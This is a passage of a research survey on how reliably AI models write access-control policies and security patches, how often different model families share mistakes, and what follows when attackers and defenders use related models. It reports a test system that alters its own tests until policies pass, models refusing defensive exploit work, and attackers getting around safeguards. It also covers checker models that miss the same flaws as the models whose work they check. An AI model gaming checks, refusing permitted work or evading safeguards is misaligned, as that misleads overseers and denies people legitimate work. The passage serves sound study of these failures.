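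The grading may also partly explain the low scores for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. An automated system that used GPT-5.5 derived the checks from the written requirements, and people reviewed only a sample. GPT-5.5 passed every check in 38.1% of scenarios, more than either newer model, although 17% of its policies were invalid. It may have scored higher because the checks reflect its own reading of ambiguous requirements.

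Other tests give higher figures. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary program, not AI, to generate the correct policies for 200 scenarios. GPT-6-Luna, writing directly from the requirement, matched 132 of them (66.0%). GPT-5.5 met the full set of limits on its first attempt in 85 of 100 tasks from another benchmark, CedarBench. Success rates range from 31% to 85% across the tests, so none of these figures can predict how often a model will get a particular company's policies right.

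Results are worse when the model also has to write the schema. The AutoCedar team took requirements for a course registration system, a conference management system and a medical records system, and derived 316 requests with known answers. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policies directly, they gave the right answer to only 109 requests (34%). In the medical system, the resources were so generic and the actions so broad that the policy could not make many of the necessary distinctions. With AutoCedar, which splits the work into small reviewed steps, the same model's policies got 268 right (85%). The researchers translated the requests into each policy's vocabulary by hand, so both figures depend partly on their judgment.

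*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reports that a single prompt to a Claude model produced a correct Rego policy for only 15.3% of 372 written rules. Most of the failures were easy to notice, because the model returned no policy at all for 295 of the rules. Of the 77 policies it wrote, 74% passed every test. The silent failures are more worrying, although there were very few cases. For three of five rules about people's own records, the policy left out the ownership condition, which would open those records to others. For four of nine rules that depended on a status such as "pending," it left out the status.

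The researchers' own system, which breaks each rule into parts before writing the policy, reached 50.3%. But it generates its own tests and adjusts them to fit the policy. If a policy requires something that a test request lacks, the system adds it to the request. If a request that should fail gets through, the system changes the request until the policy denies it. A policy with a missing or mistaken condition could therefore pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing the tests does not mean a policy matches its author's intent.

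Policies written by people are not a reliable standard either. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 public software projects and found that 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' policies, depending on the policy language, failed the official validator. This probably overstates how many were wrong, since the policies of one widely used monitoring platform became valid once the researchers added a small configuration file. In 20 projects whose Cedar policies were entirely valid, AI-written replacements produced the same result as the developers' policies on 84% to 87% of test requests. Some of the differences may be due to the developers' mistakes.

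There is less evidence on network policies. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner and Meuser (2026) had models turn help-desk requests into network access policies. The best models were up to 96.9% accurate in small networks, but some fell below 20% as the networks grew. Wessner and Meuser propose giving the model only the part of the network relevant to the request. *NetInspector* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the model uses tools to look up the state of the network and requests data it lacks. This makes failures easier to notice, because the model stops instead of guessing.

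A correct firewall rule can still fail if it is in the wrong place, because the order of the rules matters. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) proposes screening AI-written rules for dangerous patterns, such as letting any computer contact any other. Such screening would catch the worst mistakes but not a rule that is only slightly too broad.

*KubeGuard* (2025) uses a model to draft Kubernetes network policies from a program's deployment file and logs of its past traffic, rather than from a written requirement. Past traffic is an imperfect guide to what should be allowed, so the policy might block a yearly backup that the logs don't cover or permit an intruder's connection that was logged.

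### When the statement of intent is wrong

A solver can only compare a policy with the formal statement of intent it receives, so it can't catch a mistake that appears in both. Suppose a manager writes, "Ana runs the reports folder, and Ben should be able to work with the files too." The manager wants Ben only to read the files, but a model interprets "work with" to include deleting them and writes that into both the policy and the statement. The solver then proves that the two match, even though the policy wrongly lets Ben delete the reports.

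AutoCedar provides the most direct measurement of how often this happens. A model breaks the requirement into small formal conditions, and a person or another model approves each one. Software combines the approved conditions into minimum and maximum limits on what the policy allows. A model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against those limits. Whenever the solver finds a violation, the model receives feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the policy, often with a counterexample.

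This works very well if the limits are right. When CedarBench supplied them, both GPT-5.5 and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 met them in all 221 tasks, needing fewer than three attempts on average. In the 200 scenarios with independently generated policies, AutoCedar had to write the limits too. It completed 197 policies, all of which passed the solver's checks:

| Result | Policies |
|---|---|
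| Matched the correct policy | 178 |
| Wrong because the limits required access that should be denied | 16 |
| Wrong because the limits ruled out access that should be allowed | 2 |
| Wrong for both reasons | 1 |

Of the 197 policies that passed the check, 19 (9.6%) were still wrong. In 17 of those, the limits used in the check demanded too much access, so a correct policy would have failed. The rate could well be higher in practice, because the researchers generated the requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than real documents. They did not measure how many of the faulty limits a human reviewer would have caught.

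The schema can also be wrong. In one AutoCedar example, a musician lets band members download a new album. If the schema records only that a user is a "band member," and not of which band, members of any band can download the album. No later check can find this mistake, because the formal language has no way to distinguish one band's members from another's.

Having a model explain a policy in plain language doesn't reliably reveal such errors. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had models describe 587 AWS policies and then rebuild each one from the description alone. Most of the reasoning models rebuilt an equivalent policy in 86% to 94% of cases, but a Claude model did so in only 36%. Models without extended reasoning managed 15% to 46%. Yet the Claude model's descriptions of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar, so a person who compared only the descriptions could easily have missed the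 change. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

The same researchers describe a paradox, but they are too pessimistic about the value of a partial statement of what a policy should allow. They argue that if an administrator can state this exactly, ordinary software can produce the policy without a language model, and if the statement is ambiguous, there is nothing reliable to check the model's policy against. But a statement can be clear without being complete. "Nobody can pay an invoice outside business hours" doesn't define the whole payment policy, but a person can easily confirm that it is right, and a solver can use it to catch the mistake in the network rule.

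Many checks don't use even a partial statement of what the policy should do. According to the AutoCedar team, Amazon's AgentCore Policy, which translates plain language into Cedar, checks for general faults such as invalid rules and conflicts. A policy that mistakenly lets Ben delete the reports has neither fault.

Mostofa and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using different model families for the policy and the tests. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote policies from each project's code, comments and documentation. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 read the same material and wrote test requests with the expected answers. Two people reviewed 390 of the tests:

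| Language | Policy's decision matched the test | Tests that reviewers found correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

Most OpenFGA decisions depended on at most one condition, such as who owns a document, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego decisions depended on six or more. Tests written by a single model left 22% to 49% of a policy's rules, relations or lines of code untested.

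A policy can be wrong despite high agreement among the models, because they all read the same material and may misread it in the same way, as the researchers warn. In one photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let only one named user view an album called "DoePublicPhotos." Both AI-written policies let any logged-in user view it, and both passed every test. Mostofa and colleagues count this as an improvement, and the album's name suggests they may be right. But if the developers meant to admit only that one user, the policies and the tests contain the same mistake.

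## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Different AI models fail on the same questions, and give the same wrong answers, far more often than they would by chance. Models from the same developer usually share somewhat more mistakes than models from different developers, but switching developers removes only a small part of the overlap. Evidence on security work is more limited. In some tests, all the models fail on the same flaws, but the published results do not show whether the models share a blind spot or the tasks are simply hard.

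### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long tried to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running every version, and using the majority answer. Suppose three versions each give a wrong answer on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, meaning that one version's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, two or more will be wrong on about 3 inputs in a million. If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority will be wrong on 1,000 inputs in a million, the same as a single version.

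In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs really fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, describe the design. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification without communicating. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, where any difference from a reference program counted as a failure. Knight and Leveson used the programs' individual failure rates to calculate how many inputs should make at least two of them fail:

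```
expected joint failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − chance that none fails

− chance that exactly one fails)
```

The number of joint failures was so far above what independence would predict that it was high enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of these failures.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee later argued on theoretical grounds that nobody can assume separately written programs fail independently, because the programmers all work from one specification and people with similar training misread it in similar ways. Peter Bishop also pointed to gaps and ambiguities in specifications. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller argued that teams using different development methods might still produce more reliable systems. Les Hatton made the practical objection that voting among programs can be worthwhile even when their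 failures are correlated.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent products, models from several developers and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times across the million further inputs, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

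Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 65% of pairs from the same agent product and 55% of pairs from different products, so changing the product helped only a little.

The results also support Hatton's objection, though less strongly than the averages suggest. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of that 387 came from one program, which failed 10,469 times and which the other two programs in a group could easily outvote. The Codex programs that passed the initial tests never failed, so on this task choosing the best agent would have worked better than voting.

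### How researchers measure shared mistakes

Error correlation is the degree to which two models fail on the same cases, or give the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracy alone predicts. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 100 tasks. If their failures are independent, they should both fail about 4 tasks (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). A common formula compares the actual overlap with this figure, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates:

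```
correlation = (share that both fail − p₁ × p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

If two models each fail 20 of 100 tasks and 10 of those failures are shared, the correlation between their failures is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38. It would be 0 if they shared 4 failures and 1 if they shared all 20.

Multiple-choice tests can show whether two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using the published answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate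 was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People would probably also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. The differences between pairs of models say more about why they agree. Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed:

| Factor | HELM | Hugging Face |
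|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | not available | +7.6 points |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

"Well above average" here means one standard deviation. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer, while on Hugging Face's leaderboard the two effects were closer in size. Models from different developers can also have a hidden connection. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

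Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for chance. It starts with how often two models agree on any answer, right or wrong, and subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

```
score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, by chance both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they would choose the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 1.3% and brings the expected agreement to 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, the score is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so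 two models that barely prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had higher similarity scores on both sets of questions. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this trend, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture alone did not appear to prevent it.

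Faulty answer keys could produce part of the same trend. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Those 20 are 5% of the apparent mistakes of a model that misses 400 questions, but a third of those of a model that misses 60, and other good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small study of GPT and Claude models, lists flawed questions among the possible reasons for shared confident errors. All four of its models got 6 of the same 46 science questions wrong.

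### Newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm that models from different developers share many errors, but they disagree on how much a shared developer adds. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether simple claims were true, and read each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports how often models make the same error when they choose the better of two answers. The error correlations were as follows:

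| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, choosing the better answer | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 |

Even the largest drop in the table, from 0.36 to 0.26, had little practical effect. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. When they read the models' internal activity in another way, the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

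According to the formula for error correlation, if two models each fail 20% of tasks, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of tasks both fail from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both failure rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A team that accepts a less accurate model to get one from another developer can therefore easily end up with more shared errors.

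A vote among many models can also do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote lost that answer when more models agreed on a wrong one. Correlated errors are probably not the only cause, because an equal vote also lets weaker models overrule the best one.

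Comparing models two at a time can understate how often all of them fail. In a larger test, Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that accounted for the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

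Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict shared mistakes than the developer's name. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers of two models compressed together. Compression software saves space by finding repeated patterns, so answers with a similar structure compress better as a pair. Models whose answers differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen with this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other, equally capable groups.

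### Do better models share more mistakes?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* supports the 2025 finding that capable models make similar mistakes. The strongest commercial models had an error correlation of about 0.4 with one another but only 0.07 with smaller open models. Different failure rates may explain part of that gap, because they limit how high the correlation can go. If one model fails 5% of tasks and another fails 30%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.35, even if the second fails every task the first does. On a second set of questions, about safety, the commercial models lost most of their lead in accuracy. GPT, Claude and Grok models still shared more errors with one another than the open models did, but Gemini models barely differed from the open ones, with a correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.29.

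In a study of programming, by contrast, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker models shared. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared which further tests the remaining programs failed.

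The results may conflict less than they seem. Most of the 12 models were fairly weak, so a strong model's failures were mostly compared with those of weaker models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found little overlap between strong and weak models. When Nogueira and colleagues combined two strong models, voting brought only a moderate share of the improvement that would be possible if the models' errors were independent. Their study did not include the largest commercial models, so it does not show whether those models are becoming more alike in how they program.

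On ordinary tests, an average of 66% of program pairs still failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, the average was 72%. Edge cases include the largest and smallest values an input can take. Many vulnerabilities also lie there, such as the one triggered by requesting picture -1 in the photo-album program. The calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so some of the overlap arises because certain tests are harder than others.

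Voting among five programs from different models raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models reached 97%, slightly less than the 98% that GPT-OSS, one of the pair, reached alone.

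Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures could look more varied than they were. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of using totals, such as the size of a grid, when the task depended on how the values were arranged.

### The 67 tasks that no agent solved

In PatchBench, the strict test of AI-written patches, all 11 agents failed on the same 67 of 213 tasks. The agents' published solve rates show how unlikely this would be if they failed independently. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks, so it failed 40.8%. Multiplying the failure rates of all 11 agents gives the chance that every one of them fails on a given task:

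```
0.408 × 0.418 × 0.432 × 0.516 × 0.521 × 0.559
      × 0.573 × 0.577 × 0.620 × 0.685 × 0.704  ≈ 0.0011

0.0011 × 213 tasks ≈ 0.23 tasks
```

Independence predicts that the agents would probably not all fail on even one task. The actual number is nearly 300 times the expected 0.23.

This rules out independent failures, but it does not prove that models from the same family share blind spots. A simpler explanation is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 67 tasks are too hard for any current agent, and the agents fail independently on the other 146. We would then expect all 11 agents to fail on 67 tasks, which matches the observed result, even if no family has a weakness of its own.

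The 11 agents are also not 11 separate models. GPT-5.6 Sol runs in five of them, including Atlantis, which combines it with Claude Opus 4.8. Every agent uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A fairer calculation takes only the best agent built on a single developer's models for each of the three companies:

```
0.408 (OpenAI) × 0.432 (Anthropic) × 0.559 (Google) × 213 tasks ≈ 21 tasks
```

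These three agents failed at least 67 of the same tasks, more than three times the number expected if their failures were independent. Shared models therefore explain only part of the original gap. Differences in task difficulty could explain the rest.

The oracle may also have rejected good patches, because an acceptable repair can produce different output from the reference patch. Shen and colleagues found no such mistake among the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, but they didn't review the other agents' patches or Codex patches that failed the project's tests. If the oracle accepts only one of several good patches for a task, that task can look impossible for all 11 agents.

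The patches themselves offer better evidence that the agents make similar mistakes. About half of the Codex patches that stopped the original proof of concept but failed validation had only added a narrow check near the crash. Shen and colleagues found this mistake about as often with Anthropic's and Google's models:

| Agent | Patches with only a narrow check |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 of 81 (51%) |
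| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39 of 72 (54%) |

Similar training may not be why three developers' models made such similar mistakes. Every agent received a sanitizer report that pointed to the crash, and PatchBench includes only flaws whose cause lies elsewhere. The same misleading clue could lead quite different models, or people, to the same mistake. In the FLAWED study, for example, many AI-written patches for the Linux flaw Copy Fail contained the same off-by-one error as the maintainers' first fix.

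To find blind spots specific to one model family, researchers would need each agent's result on each task. They could then check whether, among tasks of similar difficulty, two agents built on OpenAI models fail the same tasks more often than an OpenAI agent and an equally good Anthropic agent do.

### Other evidence from finding and patching flaws

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) compared 14 older models on 15 real Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial variants of them. Each model saw only the vulnerable function and had one attempt to fix it. Between them, the models fixed 18 of the 56 flaws, as judged by tests that tried to exploit them. No model fixed the other 38.

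Only two flaws were fixed by one model alone. The two best models, from DeepSeek and Mistral, each fixed 14 flaws, and adding all the other models to either one would have fixed only four more. The models' successes overlapped heavily, but several of the 14 models were versions of the same model and the 41 variants came from the same 15 original flaws, so the study provides much less independent evidence than you would expect from its totals.

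One of the flaws that no model fixed was in Batik, a Java library for vector graphics. A full repair required changing a setting in the code and upgrading the library in a separate file, which the researchers did not give the models. Most models changed the setting, but none made both changes. The missing file explains their shared failure better than a shared weakness does.

The most direct claim that models make the same mistakes when looking for vulnerabilities comes from *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers gave 150 pieces of code, about half of them vulnerable, to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to a specialized security model built by their employer, SuperIntel. The specialized model performed best. The paper reports "universal blind spots," samples that every model got wrong, but does not say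 how many there were.

The seven models missed between 8% and 26% of the vulnerable samples. If their misses were independent, the chance that all seven would miss a given sample would be less than one in a million, so even one such sample would be more overlap than independence predicts. The number of such samples matters mainly for judging how serious the problem is, since a few among 150 would be a much smaller problem than a few dozen.

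Some of these samples may not be missed vulnerabilities. A model received credit only if it also named the exact category of the flaw, so one that noticed the flaw but chose a related category would count as having failed. The examples that Dahiya and colleagues give are confusions between related categories, such as weak encryption and a password written into the code, or two kinds of missing permission check. A security team would much prefer this kind of mistake to being told that the code was safe.

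Every model also raised false positives on some of the harmless samples, according to the report. This fits the general models' tendency to call code vulnerable, with false-positive rates of 15% to 46%. SuperIntel's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its ranking of the models, but it is less of a concern for this finding because SuperIntel's own model also raised false positives.

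### From general tests to security work

Researchers have measured how strongly errors correlate between model families on exam questions, mathematics, simple claims and short programs. In security, they have mostly counted the tasks that every model fails or that only one model solves. The idea that models from one family miss the same vulnerabilities because they share training is an inference from the tests outside security.

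The general tests could overstate or understate how often models make the same mistakes when writing defenses. Models that fail a multiple-choice question will often agree because it has only a few wrong answers, while a patch can be wrong in many more ways. On the other hand, Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with clear specifications and one correct behavior, which they consider the best case for independent failures. Real software has unwritten requirements that several models can misread in the same way.

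There is even less evidence about detection rules and security policies. The closest example is the photo-sharing project, where models from four developers apparently interpreted an album's access rule the same way, but one album isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

These studies also compare models doing the same job, whereas an attacker's model searches for a flaw in a finished patch instead of writing one. Two models that write equally poor patches may differ in how well they find the flaws in them.

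## What changes when attacker and defender use the same model family?

Sharing a model family does the most harm when a defender uses related models to write and check a patch, rule or policy, because the checker may miss the same flaws as the writer. An attacker who uses that family may also overlook some of those flaws, but this gives no protection against attackers who use other models or search by hand. No published study isolates how much a shared family changes an attacker's chances. In one set of trials, models exploited many flaws that they could not repair, so a defender shouldn't expect an attacker's related model to miss the flaws left in the defense.

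### Two kinds of overlap

An invented example shows why overlap with a checker and overlap with an attacker have opposite effects. A defender's model searches a program with 1,000 flaws, fixes 800 and misses 200. Another model then searches the program, working either for the defender or for an attacker:

| The other model | If it checks for the defender | If it works for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
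| Misses exactly the same flaws | 200 flaws remain | The attacker finds none of the 200 |
| Independently finds 80% of flaws | 40 flaws remain | The attacker finds 160 of the 200 |

The defender wants a checker to find as many of the 200 flaws as possible and an attacker to find as few as possible. If the attacker's model misses the same flaws as the defender's, that protection is fragile, because all 200 flaws are still there and someone with a different model could find them. A team that tests its program by having the same model attack it may also conclude that no flaws remain, because the attacks will fail.

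Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure the overlap between the writer and the checker:

```
ratio = share of cases where a flaw gets past both
        / (share where the writer leaves a flaw × share of flaws the checker misses)
```

The checker's miss rate is measured on flaws planted independently of the writer. A ratio of 1 means the writer and checker fail independently. In the example, the independent checker has a ratio of 0.04 / (0.2 × 0.2), or 1, and the identical one has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.04, or 5.

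Real models fall between these extremes. With the error correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found on simple claims, and a 20% miss rate for every model, the results for the 1,000 flaws would be:

| Attacker's model | Flaws both models miss | Flaws the attacker finds among the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical misses | 200 | 0 |
| Same family (0.36) | 98 | 102 |
| Different family (0.26) | 82 | 118 |
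| Independent | 40 | 160 |

An attacker from the same model family as the defender would still find about half of the flaws the defender missed, only 16 fewer than an attacker from another family. This estimate uses correlations from a task outside security, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

### What the example leaves out

An attacker needs only one usable flaw. Suppose the attacker's model is so similar to the defender's that it has only a 1% chance of finding each of the 200 remaining flaws. If those chances are independent, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one. With 40 flaws left, that chance falls to 33%. Reducing the number of flaws therefore protects the defender much more reliably than hoping the attacker has the same blind spots.

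Attackers can also try many times, but repeated attempts by the same model help less than independent attempts would. If every attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 in CWE-bench had an independent 67.1% chance of success, four attempts would solve 98.8% of the tasks, but Opus solved only 79.2%. GPT-6 Astra's results were even more consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that it succeeded in all four attempts on 138 of the 250 tasks, failed all four on 68, and had mixed results on 44.

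Changing models adds more. Opus 5.5 never solved 52 of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of those. Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 28 of the 52, and the ten other agents together solved 32. If GPT-6 Astra's failures had been independent of Opus's, it would have solved about 38. An attacker using another family's model would therefore probably find some of the flaws a defender missed, but a smaller share than the 80% in the invented example. An attacker might do better than these results suggest, because they measure repair, and an agent that failed may have found the flaw but fixed it badly.

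A defense written with this year's model also has to withstand next year's stronger models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring or blocking them. Some attackers also work by hand, and a person who knows how companies approve invoices might notice a gap in a payment policy that several models overlook.

Using the same model can help the attacker, who then has a private copy of the defender's tool to practice on. Ghanem cites research by Demontis and colleagues in which inputs designed to fool one machine-learning model also fooled others with a similar structure. This matters most when a model decides in real time whether an email or a program is malicious, and less for a finished patch, which behaves the same way whichever model wrote it.

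Defenders have the advantage of knowing what their software is supposed to do and how they have set it up. They can also test a change for as long as they like before installing it, unless an attack is already under way. But anyone can read open-source code, and a public patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

### Who gets the strongest models

Even within one model family, attackers and defenders often have different versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is broadly available and has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos is for vetted organizations. Security teams apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Members of Project Glasswing move into the program's Specialized Access tier.

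The safeguards affect which requests the model will carry out, but probably not which flaws it can recognize. An attacker who got around Fable's safeguards would therefore have nearly the same blind spots as a defender using Mythos.

Some defenders benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches, which a person must approve. Customers receive the findings but can't instruct the model, so they can't ask it to write an exploit.

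OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends as a starting point for most defenders, offers general models with fewer restrictions on defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Applicants for either level must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal commitments about how they will use the models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models complete advanced requests, such as developing an exploit:

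| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

These figures mostly reflect how often a model refuses, so GPT-5.6-Cyber isn't necessarily nearly 50 times as skilled as GPT-5.6 Sol. They also show that a defender with Blue access would have trouble using the model to stage a realistic attack on a new patch. An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had already complained of frequent refusals.

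Published test scores can also overstate what ordinary users can do. In *ExploitGym*, Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities to turn into working exploits. They ran their main experiments through trusted-access programs with the safeguards switched off, to measure the limits of the models' abilities.

The defenders' head start may be short. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*). Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* criticizes the US government for concentrating on restricting models instead of helping critical infrastructure operators defend themselves. Delaying attackers helps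 only if defenders use the time, and many defenders have neither access to the best models nor the staff to act on what the models find.

### Trials in which the same agents attack and defend

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, measured attack and defense on the same flaws. They set up 25 real systems with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task:

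| Agent | Exploited a given flaw | Patched a given flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five simpler agents | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

When the agents had to find a flaw themselves, the best one succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The patching scores are weak evidence of a large advantage for defenders, because a patch only had to stop one known exploit and leave the system working. PatchBench later showed how much such a test can overstate success. The agents also attacked only the original programs, not each other's patches, and all of these models are now old.

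Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, made a similar comparison with newer models and 209 publicly known flaws, mostly errors in how a program uses memory. The agents received the same crash report whether they were attacking or repairing:

| Agent | Exploited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
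| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Opus 4.7 must have exploited at least 47 flaws that it failed to repair, and GPT-5.5 at least 23. In 20 of the cases tested, the program used memory after releasing it. Opus exploited all 20 but repaired only 11. This is good evidence against assuming that a model will overlook a flaw as an attacker because it failed to repair it as a defender. It is weaker evidence about undiscovered flaws, because the agents already had crash reports showing that something was wrong.

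The researchers also tested seven agents on five pieces of software with flaws that had no public description or fix, including some that were still unpatched. Attack scores were higher than repair scores on three of the five. The two scores use different criteria, so comparing the agents' attack scores with each other is safer. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack, while the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 scored 0.59, 0.53 and 0.52. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.13, perhaps partly because it refused some of the work. Strong attacking ability would therefore have remained available even if access to American models had been restricted.

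In other trials, agents attacked and defended at the same time. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. The two teams in each match received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other. Every team had one attacking and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The 46 teams achieved the following:

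| Result | Teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's computer | 13 (28.3%) |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services available | 11 (23.9%) |
| Did both and had no intruder | 7 (15.2%) |

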